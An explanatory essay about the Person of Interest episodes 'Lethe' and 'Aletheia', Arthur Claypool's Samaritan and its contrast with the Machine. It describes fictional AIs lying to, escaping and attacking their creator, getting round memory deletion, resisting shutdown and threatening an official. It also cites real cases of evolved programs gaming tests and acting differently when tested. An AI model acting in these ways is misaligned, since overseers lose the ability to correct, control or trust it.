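# The Person of Interest episode "Aletheia" and Arthur Claypool, the creator of Samaritan

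## What happens in "Aletheia", and what does a new viewer need to know first?

"Aletheia" is the twelfth episode of the third season of *Person of Interest*, an American crime and science fiction series created by Jonathan Nolan that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. Lucas O'Connor wrote the episode and Richard J. Lewis directed it. It first aired on January 7, 2014, and is the second half of a two-part story. The first half, "Lethe", written by Erik Mountain and also directed by Lewis, aired on December 17, 2013, and ended with three of the heroes at gunpoint. The story is about Arthur Claypool (Saul Rubinek), a dying computer scientist, and Samaritan, an artificial intelligence he built for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The government shut Samaritan down in 2005.

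### The series up to this point

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a reclusive billionaire programmer named Harold Finch (Michael Emerson) built a surveillance AI called the Machine for the US government. It uses electronic communications and camera feeds to predict who is about to be involved in violence. It gives its users only a person's Social Security number, which the characters call a "number", and they have to find out whether that person is the victim or the killer.

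The Machine sorts its cases into two groups. Terrorism cases are "relevant", and their numbers go to Northern Lights, a secret government programme that sends agents to deal with the people concerned. Ordinary murders are "irrelevant" to the government, and Finch receives those numbers privately and tries to prevent the crimes with a small team. John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former soldier and CIA officer, does most of the fighting. Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) used to kill people for Northern Lights until her employers tried to kill her. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a once-corrupt New York detective who helps without knowing that the Machine exists.

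Root (Amy Acker) is a hacker and former contract killer who reveres the Machine. The Machine has picked her as its "analog interface", the human through whom it speaks and acts. Finch does not trust her, and when "Lethe" begins, he is holding her prisoner in the library that serves as the team's base.

Before this episode, the Machine secretly moved itself, so neither Finch nor the government knows where it is. A corrupt policeman also shot and killed Joss Carter, a detective and the team's closest ally. Reese has left the team, and Finch has stopped answering the Machine's calls.

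### Who wants Samaritan

The official who runs Northern Lights goes only by her title, Control (Camryn Manheim). She still receives numbers from the Machine but cannot control it, and Nice Girls TV's *Person of Interest Recap* describes her telling Finch she worries that the numbers will stop. According to Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2014), she most wants the Machine back under her direction. Samaritan would be her second choice.

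Peter Collier (Leslie Odom Jr.), who leads the violent anti-surveillance group Vigilance, wants Samaritan's code as evidence, not to run a surveillance system. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2025), a scene-by-scene recap, he vows to use it to expose what the government has done to its citizens.

The third party is Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company. John Greer (John Nolan), a former British spy, runs its operations. Viewers knew little about Decima in January 2014. Doux Reviews could report only that it had tried to reach the Machine with a computer virus, and wished for some hint of Greer's motives. A hint comes later in the season, in the episode "Death Benefit". According to MetaFilter's account of *Person of Interest*, Greer offers Samaritan to a US senator as a system that, unlike the Machine, will obey the government.

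Finch wants nobody to have it.

### "Lethe"

Finch walks past ringing payphones on a New York street, refusing to answer the Machine's calls about a new number. Root gives him the number instead, after asking him for a particular book and using it to work out the digits. The number is Claypool's, and Finch recognises his photograph because the two were friends as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

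Claypool is in hospital with a terminal brain tumour and a failing memory, and he blurts out details of his secret NSA work to anyone within earshot. Secret Service agents guard him. A wife called Diane keeps visiting with flowers, but Claypool does not know her and shouts at her to go away. Shaw, posing as a doctor, discovers that someone has already questioned him under sodium pentothal, a so-called truth serum. The questioner works for Vigilance and learns little more than a remark about something belonging to "Rudy". Soon afterwards the guards collapse from drugged food, and Collier arrives with a squad of gunmen. Finch has to fetch Claypool himself, and Claypool recognises him at once.

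They escape to a hotel with Shaw and Diane. There, Claypool explains that Samaritan was an AI for predicting terrorist attacks, and that the government destroyed it in 2005, a few weeks before it would have been ready. Finch and Shaw realise that he is describing a second Machine. Claypool is frightened that he remembers Finch so well and Diane not at all. Then he remembers that he buried Diane two years earlier.

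The woman in the room is Control. She whispers into a wrist radio, and her enforcer Hersh (Boris McGiver) bursts in with armed men. By protecting Claypool, Shaw has led her former employer straight to Finch. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review of "Lethe" observes that two such clever people might have taken the odd gap in Claypool's memory as a warning. Mark (2017), in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S03E11*, convincingly explains why Finch didn't. Flashbacks through the episode show the young Finch caring for a father who is losing his memory, so Finch is especially unlikely to doubt a wife whose sick husband no longer recognizes her.

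Control demands the Samaritan drives from Claypool and the Machine from Finch, and promises that only the man who talks will leave. The Machine is listening, and in the closing moments it changes Samaritan's status from "Deactivated" to "Unknown". MetaFilter users also spotted the line "Retasking Analog Interface" on its display, a reference to Root.

Meanwhile, Reese has been drinking in Colorado, in a bar his father once owned. Fusco has followed him there, hoping to bring him home. The two get into a fistfight outside as a police car pulls up.

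### "Aletheia": the rescue and the bank

Control gets no answer from Claypool, who seems unable to remember, and she orders Shaw's execution. Root comes in shooting, a pistol in each hand. Finch, Shaw and Claypool reach a lift and then a car, but Hersh shoots Root and takes her prisoner. According to TV Tropes' *Recap*, Hersh first shoots out the room's camera so that the Machine cannot see the danger and warn her.

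Root takes no further part in the hunt for Samaritan. She spends most of the episode in a cage, where Control injects her alternately with sedatives and stimulants and questions her about how to get access to the Machine. When Root admits that the Machine communicates through her, Control cuts a small bone out of her right ear, without anaesthetic, to break the connection.

Claypool has fooled Control. His tumour is real, but he was partly acting when he went blank in the hotel room, and a backup of Samaritan does exist. It is stored on two tape cartridges, which the characters call drives, in a safe deposit box at a New York bank. Claypool has hidden the key inside a medical alert medallion and rented the box as Rudiger Smoot, an alias from his student days. Shaw connects the alias with "Rudy", the name that Vigilance's interrogator heard in the hospital, and Vigilance presumably finds the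 bank through that name. A manager leads Finch and Claypool down to the vault while Shaw keeps watch above.

Vigilance members blind the security cameras with lasers, and Collier walks in with others from the group. A police SWAT team pulls up outside, and Shaw spots Hersh among the officers, who are Northern Lights agents in disguise. Finch slams the vault door as Collier reaches it, but a bullet hits the bank manager in the leg before the door closes.

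A stalemate follows. Shaw can't risk attacking Collier's men, because only they are keeping Hersh's men out. Hersh telephones Collier and offers him a minute to walk away, but Collier assumes that Hersh will kill them all anyway and stays. In the vault, Finch treats the manager's wound while Shaw instructs him by radio, and Claypool opens the box and takes out the drives. Finch argues that the drives are too dangerous to keep. After some anguish, Claypool crushes them underfoot.

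Shaw plans to get everyone out by blasting a way into the sewers with a home-made bomb. Finch thinks this is reckless and would prefer something closer to Reese's precision. The A.V. Club's review quotes Shaw's reply: "There's a time for a scalpel, and a time for a hammer." Collier's explosives then breach the vault. Shaw shoots the first two men to enter, but Collier and the rest capture her, Finch and Claypool. When Collier hears that the drives are in pieces, he settles for Claypool and tells the others to dispose of Finch and Shaw.

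Reese and Fusco, dressed in SWAT gear, open fire from the stairs. Earlier in the episode they were in a Colorado cell, where Reese dismissed their work as delaying the inevitable and Fusco answered that the lack of any promise of winning "doesn't mean you stop fighting". Fusco then left, mentioning that Finch had gone silent and was probably in trouble, and Reese evidently changed his mind about staying behind. Some summaries say the two infiltrated Collier's gang, but MetaFilter and TV Tropes both describe SWAT uniforms, and Nice Girls TV describes black tactical gear. The SWAT version also makes more sense, because Hersh's agents wear gas masks and two extra men could pass among them.

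Collier escapes, and Finch's group leaves through the sewers. Hersh corners the last Vigilance man in the building and demands the drives, and the man pulls the pin from a grenade. Hersh survives the explosion, although The A.V. Club took it for his exit from the series.

Root frees herself at about the same time. The Machine has been sending her Morse code through Control's phone, at a pitch too high for Control, who is older, to hear. Root also stole a knife from Control's pocket while Control was operating on Root's ear. She cuts herself loose and holds the knife to Control while the Machine, speaking through Root, warns Control not to pursue it.

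### The theft

The next day, Finch is sitting with Claypool in a private hospital when Root telephones to say that the Samaritan drives are in the wrong hands. Finch cannot see how, because he believes he watched Claypool destroy them. The bank manager was an impostor. According to Female Villains Wiki's *Bank Manager (Person of Interest)*, she was a Decima operative (Jennifer Lim) who murdered the real manager, Karen Wallace, took the drives and left fakes in the box. Finch then sees footage of her making the swap.

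Both TV Tropes and Nice Girls TV place the switch before Finch and Claypool reached the bank. So Control's agents and Vigilance fought a gun battle over worthless copies, and Claypool's sacrifice destroyed nothing of value. Closing the vault door kept Collier out for a while, but it also shut Finch and Claypool in with the thief, whose leg Finch then bandaged. Decima never fired a shot in the siege, and none of the other sides knew it was competing.

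Root's discovery comes too late to change any of this. She tells Finch that the drives would be safe if the two of them had worked together, as the Machine had wanted since the start of "Lethe". It is hard to say whether she is right, because she was in a cage when the siege of the bank began. She also passes on a kindness from the Machine, which plays old footage of the real Diane on Claypool's television.

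Reese comes to the library to say goodbye, but Finch thinks he has come back for good. Reese returned only to protect Finch and no longer trusts the Machine, which sent the team to save strangers but did not save Carter. He doubts that it cares "who matters and who doesn't". PopOptiq's *Person of Interest, Season 3, Episode 12* interprets this as a loss of faith more than grief, and the dialogue supports that reading. Finch asks Reese to stay, but Reese leaves.

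In the last scene, the false manager meets her employer, Greer. He checks that she has not looked at the drives' contents or told anybody about them, then shoots her. He walks off with the drives, promising Samaritan that it is "destined for great things".

### The two titles

*Aletheia* is Greek for truth or disclosure. The word adds a negative prefix to the root of Lethe, the river of forgetfulness in the Greek underworld, so it literally means something like "un-forgetting" or "unconcealment". MetaFilter connects the title with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word to mean things coming into the open rather than statements being correct.

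The title "Lethe" fits because Claypool has forgotten that his wife died, which lets Control pose as her. "Aletheia" fits a run of confessions and discoveries. Claypool admits he faked some of his forgetting, and a note in the deposit box, in his own handwriting, reminds him what happened to Samaritan just before it was shut down. After years of silence, Finch tells Claypool, an old friend, about the Machine. Root explains to Control how the Machine has been talking to her. MetaFilter remarks that these people are forced to be open without necessarily being truthful. The impostor in the vault is the extreme case, since she hears most of the disclosures and the characters learn who she is only after Decima has the drives.

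## Who is Arthur Claypool, and how did he build Samaritan?

Claypool, Finch and a fellow student, Nathan Ingram, were close friends at MIT in the early 1980s. Ingram later founded a software company, with Finch working in the background. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Harold Finch*, they divided the work on the Machine in the same way, with Finch writing it anonymously while Ingram took the credit and dealt with officials. Claypool went to work for the NSA. The story never explains why he parted from the other two, a question raised in Doux Reviews. Ingram died in a bombing in 2010, and when Finch tells Claypool this at the bank, Claypool reacts as if hearing it for the first time.

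Viewers learn about the friendship mostly from the two men reminiscing about pranks. Claypool recalls one at a Harvard–Yale football game, which MetaFilter connects with a real event of November 1982, when a black balloon marked "MIT" rose out of the Harvard field during play. Claypool hid Samaritan, a secret government AI, in a safe deposit box under the name Rudiger Smoot. Finch had invented Smoot on a dare to create a person convincing enough to open a bank account. The surname is another MIT joke, after Oliver Smoot, a student whose friends used his body as a ruler to measure a bridge.

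After the attacks of 2001, the NSA hired several contractors to build a system that could find terrorists in surveillance data. According to TV Tropes, Claypool had his contract while Finch was working on the Machine. According to The A.V. Club, Claypool realized that such a system had to understand its data as well as collate it. He designed Samaritan to learn from experience and upgrade itself. The A.V. Club's reviewer writes that Claypool reached this insight independently of Finch, but according to Person of Interest Wiki, Finch started the Machine from Claypool's ideas about AI. Both could be true if the ideas go back to their student days and each man then built his own system without knowing about the other's.

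Claypool's official job was IT consultant at a software company in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The secrecy around his real work may have damaged his marriage. In "Lethe", Control, posing as his wife, tells Shaw that there was so much he couldn't discuss that they eventually stopped talking altogether. This is the fullest description of the marriage in either episode, but it is weak evidence because it comes from an impostor.

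### What Claypool has forgotten

Claypool has a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. When Shaw, posing as a doctor, asks how he is, he says he suspects "more honeybee than dragonfly", meaning he has little time left. Finch, his friend, compares the tumour's effect to a corrupted file system. Claypool often believes it is still 2005, and shouts at people in the hospital that he has to fix Samaritan before "they" kill it.

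Claypool fakes some of his forgetting, giving Control a blank look when she asks for the drives. But his outbursts are surely real, because a man trying to protect a secret would not shout it at strangers. He also seems to have truly forgotten Diane's death, since the memory frightens him when it returns.

More importantly, Claypool has forgotten that he finished Samaritan, and believes he never did. His note in the safe deposit box is dated February 2005, and he cannot remember why he wrote it. He has no reason to pretend by then, since only Finch and an apparently harmless bank manager are in the vault with him. He works out that he wrote the note the day before the shutdown, when Samaritan was already finished.

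### The breakthrough of February 2005

Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan* gives the most detailed account of what Claypool then remembers, and dates it to February 24, 2005. His code should have produced a true artificial intelligence, but he decided that it was "too perfect" and forced Samaritan to delete pieces of itself. This triggered evolutionary algorithms, and after a reboot and ten hours Samaritan had repaired the damage. After 360,000 iterations of this process, Claypool was able to bring Samaritan to life for thirty seconds. In his words, "it was going to either live, or die trying, and it lived."

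An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design by trial and error. A programmer begins with a set of candidate designs and a test that scores each one. The algorithm throws out the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes combines two of them, and tests the new batch. After enough rounds, the surviving designs can be extremely good at the test, and the programmer may have no idea how they work.

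Claypool's account is loose, but he seems to have applied this to the holes in Samaritan's code. The algorithm generated new code to fill the gaps, the system restarted, and the versions that ran best became the basis for the next attempt. Damaging a program because it is too good can make sense, since a program that works only when every part is exactly right may fail as soon as anything changes. One that has had to work around missing parts should be sturdier. The episode also borrows a line from Ernest Hemingway's novel *A Farewell to Arms*, about people who break and become "strong in the broken places", which roughly describes Claypool's method.

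If the ten hours cover all 360,000 iterations, they come to ten a second. Run one after another, each version of Samaritan had a tenth of a second to fill its gaps, restart and face a test. The thirty seconds of life can't describe every attempt unless 300 copies ran side by side for the whole ten hours, since 360,000 thirty-second runs in sequence would take 125 days. Side-by-side copies seem unlikely, because Person of Interest Wiki says the run was short because no chip in 2005 was fast enough for Samaritan at full power. Most likely only the final version ran for thirty seconds, and the algorithm judged all the others almost instantly.

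### What the method selects for

Evolution of this kind produces whatever the test rewards, which can differ greatly from what the programmer wanted. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected real examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), and one is close to Claypool's case. Researchers used an evolutionary system to repair a faulty program meant to sort lists of numbers. Their test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The "repaired" program passed by returning an empty list every time, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

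Claypool never says what his test was. A tenth of a second is long enough to check that a program starts, or that it correctly answers a few quick problems, but too short to find out how it would treat people, and nothing in his story suggests that he tried. His description, to live or die trying, makes the test sound as if a program only had to survive. If so, he was selecting for the ability to recover from deletion, which is useful in a system that has to keep running through hardware faults but worrying in one that somebody may later need to cut back or switch off.

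Ordinary storage systems rebuild lost data without wanting anything, so Samaritan's ability to repair damage doesn't show that it wanted to survive. It might have come out of the ten hours with a drive to protect itself or with no significant drives, and Claypool had no way to tell which.

The thirty seconds wouldn't have helped much. They could show that Samaritan ran without crashing and perhaps that it gave intelligent answers. A system's goals show in its choices, especially when it could advance its goals at someone else's expense, and a program newly started on a laboratory computer has few such choices to make. A benevolent Samaritan and a ruthless one could have behaved identically for half a minute. Even a longer test can mislead, as in another of Lehman and Clune's cases. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was evolving small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any that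 had begun to copy themselves faster, so he measured their speed in a separate test environment. The programs evolved not to copy themselves when they received that environment's inputs, so they passed the test and kept multiplying quickly outside it.

In fairness to Claypool, he probably expected to have months to study what he had made. The government came the next day.

### The shutdown

The official reason for closing Samaritan was concern for civil liberties. Finch finds a record that Congress withdrew the project's funding in 2005, and Claypool recalls that the NSA closed all the competing projects at about the same time. He doesn't believe the official explanation. According to MetaFilter, he is convinced that one of the other systems worked and that the government closed the rest to hide its success.

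His evidence for this is weak, since a real political backlash against surveillance would also have closed every project at once. But in the series he is right, and the system that worked was the Machine. According to Person of Interest Wiki, one of Samaritan's counterparts, presumably the Machine, went online on the day of his breakthrough. "Lethe" takes the idea of a cover story further. When the Machine assesses Samaritan near the end, its display also lists real American intelligence programmes and labels several of them, including PRISM, as "active decoys" for Northern Lights. The NSA contractor Edward Snowden had revealed PRISM, which collects data from internet companies, only six months before the episode aired.

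The closest real parallel to Samaritan's closure is the end of Total Information Awareness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. It aimed to search huge collections of records, potentially including travel and credit card data, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The public reaction was very hostile. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003, and Congress cut off its funding that September.

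The same law still let work continue on certain tools for foreign intelligence, which it described only in a classified annex. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that major parts of the programme had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. The core prototype became "Basketball", and Genoa II, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail".

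History gives some support to Claypool's general suspicion, because the public cancellation of Total Information Awareness did not end the work. Officials kept the parts they thought useful and moved them out of public view. But the objections to the programme were sincere, and there is no evidence that Congress acted to conceal a rival system that already worked. The series is less suspicious than the reporting in one respect, because the Machine's list also includes Genoa II and labels it "deactivated".

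### The argument in the vault

Claypool had been grieving for Samaritan, which the government stopped just before it was complete. By the time his friend Finch asks him to destroy the drives, he knows that they hold a finished version of it.

Finch first says that the drives must not fall into the wrong hands. When this doesn't persuade Claypool, Finch tells him that he and Ingram built a working system themselves. PopOptiq highlights Finch's description of the Machine as "wonderful and terrible". Claypool is delighted. He says that everything slides towards chaos and that Finch's creation brings people a "cupful of order". He also calls it Finch's child and a "dancing star", an allusion to Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote that people need chaos inside themselves to give birth to a dancing star.

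Finch objects to the word "child", and Claypool replies that the distinction between a child and a machine is false because "it's all electricity". He asks whether the Machine makes Finch laugh and weep. Finch concedes that it does, and Claypool asks what could be more human.

This argument is moving but poorly reasoned. Brains use electrical signals, but so do many things that nobody would call a child. A novel can also make a reader laugh and weep. Claypool has shown that the two programmers love what they made, but whether either machine has an inner life remains an open question.

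Finch bases his decisive argument on Claypool's affection for Samaritan. He stops disputing the comparison between Samaritan and a child, and asks Claypool to think as a parent would. He says the people outside will use Samaritan to enslave others, and asks whether Claypool wants that for his child. Claypool says goodbye to Samaritan and crushes what he believes are the drives.

This is a strong case for two men in a vault with armed groups outside, because Finch doesn't have to know anything about Samaritan's code to be fairly sure that he doesn't want Control to have it. The case is weaker against Collier, who means to expose Samaritan rather than run it, but Finch could reply that Collier might not keep the drives for long.

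Finch's argument concerns who would own Samaritan, and it implies that the system would be acceptable in decent hands, such as Claypool's. This leaves out most of what matters in judging Samaritan itself. The only person who had ever seen the AI run had watched it for thirty seconds, nine years earlier, after a process that tested it for little except survival. Finch could have given that as a reason not to switch it on for anybody. It would have been much harder to say to a dying man about the thing he calls his child, which may be why Finch chose the other argument.

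Finch seems to believe the argument about ownership, however, and still makes it near the end of the series. In the penultimate episode, ".exe", he says that Claypool was a good man and that Greer and Decima must have corrupted Samaritan. Greer answers that he did not corrupt it any more than he can control it. Person of Interest Wiki infers that, if Greer is telling the truth, Samaritan was evil from its creation. That doesn't quite follow, because Samaritan may have started out with no particular concern for people, and Greer may have seen no reason to add any.

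The argument also seems to apply to the Machine, which Control wants even more than she wants Samaritan, yet Finch has not destroyed it. His best answer would be that the Machine, unlike Samaritan, can't be carried out of a bank. It has already moved itself somewhere he can't find, and later in the episode it tells Control, through Root, that it doesn't belong to anyone any more.

### Finch's father and the bedside footage

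The flashbacks in both episodes are set in Iowa, where Finch grew up, and follow him and his father, whose memory is failing. Claypool doesn't appear in them. In "Lethe", the young Finch builds a simple memory device in the kitchen in 1971 and promises a machine that will hold everything his father forgets. His father is touched, but answers that not everything broken can be fixed, and that a machine with his memories still wouldn't be him.

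"Aletheia" continues the story in 1979, with Harold packing his father's things for a care home called The Pines. He has kept working on the device, which he describes as more of a friend than a machine, and says it will one day help and protect his father. His father promises to tell everyone at the home that his son is going to change the world. In "Lethe", Claypool says that at MIT he also expected Finch to change the world.

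By October 1980 the project needs more computing power than Harold has, and his computer has caught fire. He breaks into ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. The on-screen date is October 27, the day faulty hardware caused a real ARPANET failure that lasted about four hours. Harold then visits The Pines to warn his father that men will come and call his son a traitor. His father no longer recognizes him. They used to identify birds together, so Harold points to one outside the window, hoping his father will name it, but he can't.

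TV Tropes identifies the bird as a finch, which would make it the source of Harold's later surname. MetaFilter calls it an American robin, which is more convincing because the robin is one of the first birds an American child learns, and failing to recognize it is therefore sadder. Harold leaves a field guide to birds with his father, kisses him and goes. So his habit of using birds' names as aliases is a tribute to his father.

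"Lethe" also uses this history to mislead the audience. Finch refuses to enter Claypool's hospital, and Doux Reviews assumed that he could not bear to watch another man lose his memory. He actually stays out because Claypool would recognise him. Claypool forgets nearly everyone else but knows Finch at once, unlike Finch's father, who forgot his own son.

Claypool's illness also resembles what he did to Samaritan. When he removed parts of its code, it replaced them and still worked. The tumour is destroying his memories, and he can recover at most what he wrote down or what a friend can remind him of. At the private hospital, when he admits that his memories are fading, Finch tells him that they are still there, only hidden.

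Then the Machine plays its footage on the television by the bed, showing Claypool with the real Diane and at MIT with Finch. A commenter on Doux Reviews noticed that this is what Finch first wanted his invention to do. He had promised his father a machine that would remember for him, and more than forty years later the Machine does this for Claypool, using the kind of recordings the government wanted for hunting terrorists. His father's objection from 1971 still applies, because the scene leaves it unclear whether Claypool remembers Diane or is seeing her as if for the first time.

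## How does Samaritan's design differ from the Machine's?

Samaritan never runs in "Lethe" or "Aletheia", where it is a pair of tapes that people fight over. Nearly everything the two episodes establish about its design comes from Claypool, whose memory is failing. In "Lethe" he describes an AI that understands what it watches, learns from experience and upgrades itself. These abilities don't differ much from the Machine's. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, Finch's system could already repair and patch itself in the first-season episode "No Good Deed", and its components include "evolutionary generators".

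Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, an interview published the week "Aletheia" aired, points out that both AIs came to life through repeated erasure, and TV Tropes makes the same comparison. But Claypool deleted parts of Samaritan's code to make it grow stronger, while Finch deleted the Machine's memories to stop it from growing.

Most of the contrast comes from later episodes, especially "Death Benefit", "A House Divided" and "Deus Ex Machina" at the end of the third season.

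| | The Machine | Samaritan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What users see | A Social Security number ("Pilot") | Identity, location, conclusions and a recommended action ("Deus Ex Machina") |
| Who can direct it | Nobody, without physical access to its hardware ("Bad Code") | Anyone at the controls can enter a target ("Death Benefit"); later it commands its operators ("Deus Ex Machina") |
| What it remembers | Relevant numbers and core code, after a nightly deletion ("Zero Day") | It learns from experience ("Lethe"), and no episode shows a nightly deletion |
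| How it learned to treat people | Finch rejects 42 versions and keeps one that cares ("Prophets") | No comparable training; it sorts people into threats, deviants and assets ("Deus Ex Machina") |
| Whether it acts alone | It normally leaves action to people, with exceptions ("4C") | It sets operations of its own ("Panopticon") |

### The sealed system

Finch built the Machine so that nobody could use it to look people up. In terrorism cases, it inserts a Social Security number into an FBI or NSA report without indicating its source. An official can't search for a rival by name, and someone who intercepts a number learns very little.

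The people who receive a number also learn very little from it and can badly misread it. In "4C", the episode after "Aletheia", Northern Lights receives Owen Matthews's number and assumes that the Machine is warning of embarrassing testimony, but the Machine has foreseen an assassin crashing Matthews's plane to kill him. It gets Reese onto the flight without consulting Finch.

Finch also refused to give the Machine any form of remote access, because a hacker could use it to take control. However, Ingram secretly added a back door before the government took delivery, and Finch later used it to receive the irrelevant numbers. Finch also added an emergency procedure for a catastrophic crash, in which the Machine rings a payphone and gives whoever answers full access for 24 hours. Decima's virus triggered this procedure in "Zero Day", and both Root and Reese got access.

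The harshest limit on the Machine is that it erases its memory every midnight. It rebuilds itself 1.618 seconds later from its core code and the relevant numbers. Person of Interest Wiki dates Finch's decision to impose this limit to August 11, 2006. The Machine had asked Finch whether he drank green tea, then mentioned that it was the 25th anniversary of his father's death. Finch thought the Machine shouldn't behave like a person, so he wrote the deletion code that day. As midnight approached, the Machine begged him not to use it.

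Finch gives slightly different reasons for deleting the Machine's memories in different episodes. In "Zero Day", he says the Machine had "imprinted" on him as a child does on a parent (Doux Reviews, 2013). In "B.S.O.D.", a fifth-season episode, he tells Ingram that letting it evolve beyond its code is an existential risk. Ingram thinks the deletion is cruel because memories make people who they are.

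The deletion was the Machine's most important technical limit, but it didn't work for long. The Machine invented a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, and set up a company in his name whose employees typed its encrypted memories back in. Finch and Root discover the office in "Zero Day", more than half a season before "Aletheia".

### Forty-three versions

Finch's other safeguard was moral training, and "Prophets", a fourth-season episode that Lucas O'Connor also wrote, shows how it began. On October 13, 2001, Finch is teaching an early version of the Machine about a survival scenario when he and Ingram find code neither of them wrote. The program claims Finch added it. Finch is certain it is lying and shuts it down. A version running on November 29 locks Ingram out, hacks his computer and ignores Finch's commands until he pulls the plug. On December 31, another version burns a server and tries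 to suffocate Finch after he refuses to let it out.

Finch made 43 versions of the Machine. One learned to care, and the rest tried to escape, to kill him or to kill one another. In a review of the episode, sunbunny (2014) quotes him as saying, "I need to constrain it, control it, or one day it will control us." The final version first ran on January 1, 2002. If all the failures happened between October 13 and New Year's Eve, a version failed about every two days.

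Finch also selected among versions of the Machine, though from far fewer than Claypool's 360,000 iterations. Claypool kept whatever survived deletion, while Finch kept the version that seemed to care about people. Finch's criterion was far better but much harder to check, because a version that lied skilfully could have appeared to care, and the October version had already lied to him.

Finch's lessons for the surviving version of the Machine are clearer. In "If-Then-Else" he teaches it chess to help it learn to weigh decisions, and warns it against treating people like pieces in a game. TV Tropes' *Recap* of "Death Benefit" describes the main lesson as the value of every human life, however unpleasant the person. Finch also tries to stop the Machine from giving his own safety special attention ("The Contingency"), with limited success.

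In "Prophets", Root says that the difference between the Machine and Samaritan is Finch himself. The A.V. Club agrees that his influence probably made the Machine more good-natured, and compares that influence to the team's effect on Root, a former killer. No episode shows anyone teaching Samaritan as Finch taught the Machine. Claypool had only a day between his breakthrough and the shutdown, and Greer didn't want to teach it.

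### What the Machine says to Control

Root's interrogation in "Aletheia" is good evidence of how many of these limits still held by January 2014. Control puts her own phone on a table in the cell, and the Machine uses it to send Root Morse code at a pitch Control can't hear. MetaFilter users estimated the pitch at about 14,200 hertz and decoded the message.

The message begins with "sorry". It lists sweating, a raised heart rate and quick breathing as signs that someone, presumably Control, is afraid. Then it gives two clock positions and describes a knee ligament that somebody tore in 2007 and never properly rehabilitated. These look like instructions for fighting the guards, who are on the floor by the time Root is free.

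The Machine has always collected far more than the nine-digit numbers it gives its users, but Finch designed it to withhold the rest. It no longer withholds this information from Root.

Then the Machine speaks through her, saying, "I don't belong to anyone anymore. You, however, are mine." It says that it protects Control and also guards the only thing she loves, reciting its street address in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It tells her not to question its judgement or pursue it or its agents. When Control asks what it wants, it answers, "To save you."

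The address makes this promise alarming. If Collier had recited it, Control would have taken it as a threat, and she has no way of knowing that the Machine means it differently. TV Tropes describes a hint of a "Zeroth Law Rebellion", its name for a plot in which a machine disobeys people because it puts the good of humanity first. The name alludes to the Zeroth Law in Isaac Asimov's robot fiction, which forbids a robot to harm humanity. The Machine is certainly giving orders here, and it has decided for itself what Control needs saving from.

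Yet the Machine lets Control live. After Control cuts a bone out of Root's ear, Root holds a knife to Control's head and asks the Machine what to do with her. Killing Control would be the simplest way to end the pursuit. The Machine also keeps sending relevant numbers to the government for several more episodes, so Control's programme still benefits from it.

The Machine's moral training seems to be what restrains it. Finch's technical limits don't explain the restraint, because he doesn't know where the hardware is, the Machine has already defeated the memory deletion, and Root will do almost anything it asks. Neither Control nor Finch can independently check how well the moral training worked.

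In the Gizmodo interview, series creator Jonathan Nolan offers another way to understand the scene. He compares the Machine to the CIA, which in 1959 had one group working to assassinate Fidel Castro and another courting him. The Machine can have a different relationship with each person, and it "honors the terms of the relationship that Finch wanted". Finch still gets only numbers because that is what he asked for, while Root gets everything. But the Machine keeps this limit out of respect for Finch, so it could also drop it.

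Finch had chosen to release the Machine. Before the season, BuddyTV reported Nolan's explanation that Finch did so to save it, as a parent might. The Machine impersonated a government official to confirm the order, then moved itself piece by piece over five weeks. This saved it from its owners but also gave them a reason to want a replacement.

### A system with a target box

TV Tropes describes the Machine as a shield and Samaritan as a sword. Greer has Samaritan, the Machine's replacement, and in "Death Benefit" he asks the government for 24 hours of NSA surveillance feeds from New York to demonstrate it. The interface displays "Enter Target", and Greer's programmer tells Samaritan to find Harold Finch. Samaritan immediately connects Finch with two of his aliases and with Ingram.

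At this stage Samaritan is still only a very good search tool. In the next episode, "Beta", it has found several dozen terrorists but not Finch four hours into the test, according to Person of Interest Wiki. The programmer suggests switching on its full intelligence, but Greer replies that they don't yet have the hardware.

Greer describes Samaritan differently to different people. He has already told Ross Garrison, the senator who oversees the negotiations, that it will obey the government. In "A House Divided", Garrison promises Control an "open system", one that officials can question about particular people, with deniability if the public finds out. In the same episode, Greer tells Finch that he does not intend to control Samaritan. He wants to live under a ruler that decides by pure logic, and he accuses Finch of hobbling the Machine.

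Finch answers that the Machine was developing abilities he hadn't anticipated, at an exponential rate. He says he feared that it might one day decide humanity was irrelevant, and that by then it would be too late to stop it, but Greer isn't persuaded.

Decima gets permission to use the feeds through fraud. In "Deus Ex Machina", Greer reveals that he secretly recruited Collier and steered Vigilance. Decima blows up the building where Vigilance has been holding a mock trial and lets Vigilance take the blame, and Garrison hands over the feeds. When Samaritan comes fully online, it asks Greer, "What are your commands?" According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*, he replies that it is "quite the other way around" and asks what Samaritan's commands are for him and his colleagues. Samaritan begins calculating an answer.

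Whatever Claypool had built into Samaritan, it asked for instructions when it came online, and a different operator could have given it some. Samaritan might not have followed human direction for long, but Greer declined to give it any from the start.

Root and the Machine have prepared for this. In "Beta" Root stole seven of Samaritan's servers, which three hackers altered. She and Shaw smuggle the servers into Samaritan's New Jersey data centre just before it is activated. Each server makes Samaritan ignore one false identity, and Finch, Reese, Shaw, Root and the three hackers have one each. Samaritan still sees their faces on camera but treats them as ordinary people. Fusco gets no false identity, and Doux Reviews (2014) notes that he isn't on Samaritan's list of targets.

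Samaritan's talent for repair may not have exposed the altered servers because they appeared to work, giving plausible but false answers. This explanation is weaker by season five, when Samaritan gets "internal errors" on looking at the team and still can't correct them. The servers hide seven people but don't limit what Samaritan does to anyone else. In season four, Greer works out that Samaritan has a blind spot and sends a human agent, Martine Rousseau, who finds Shaw.

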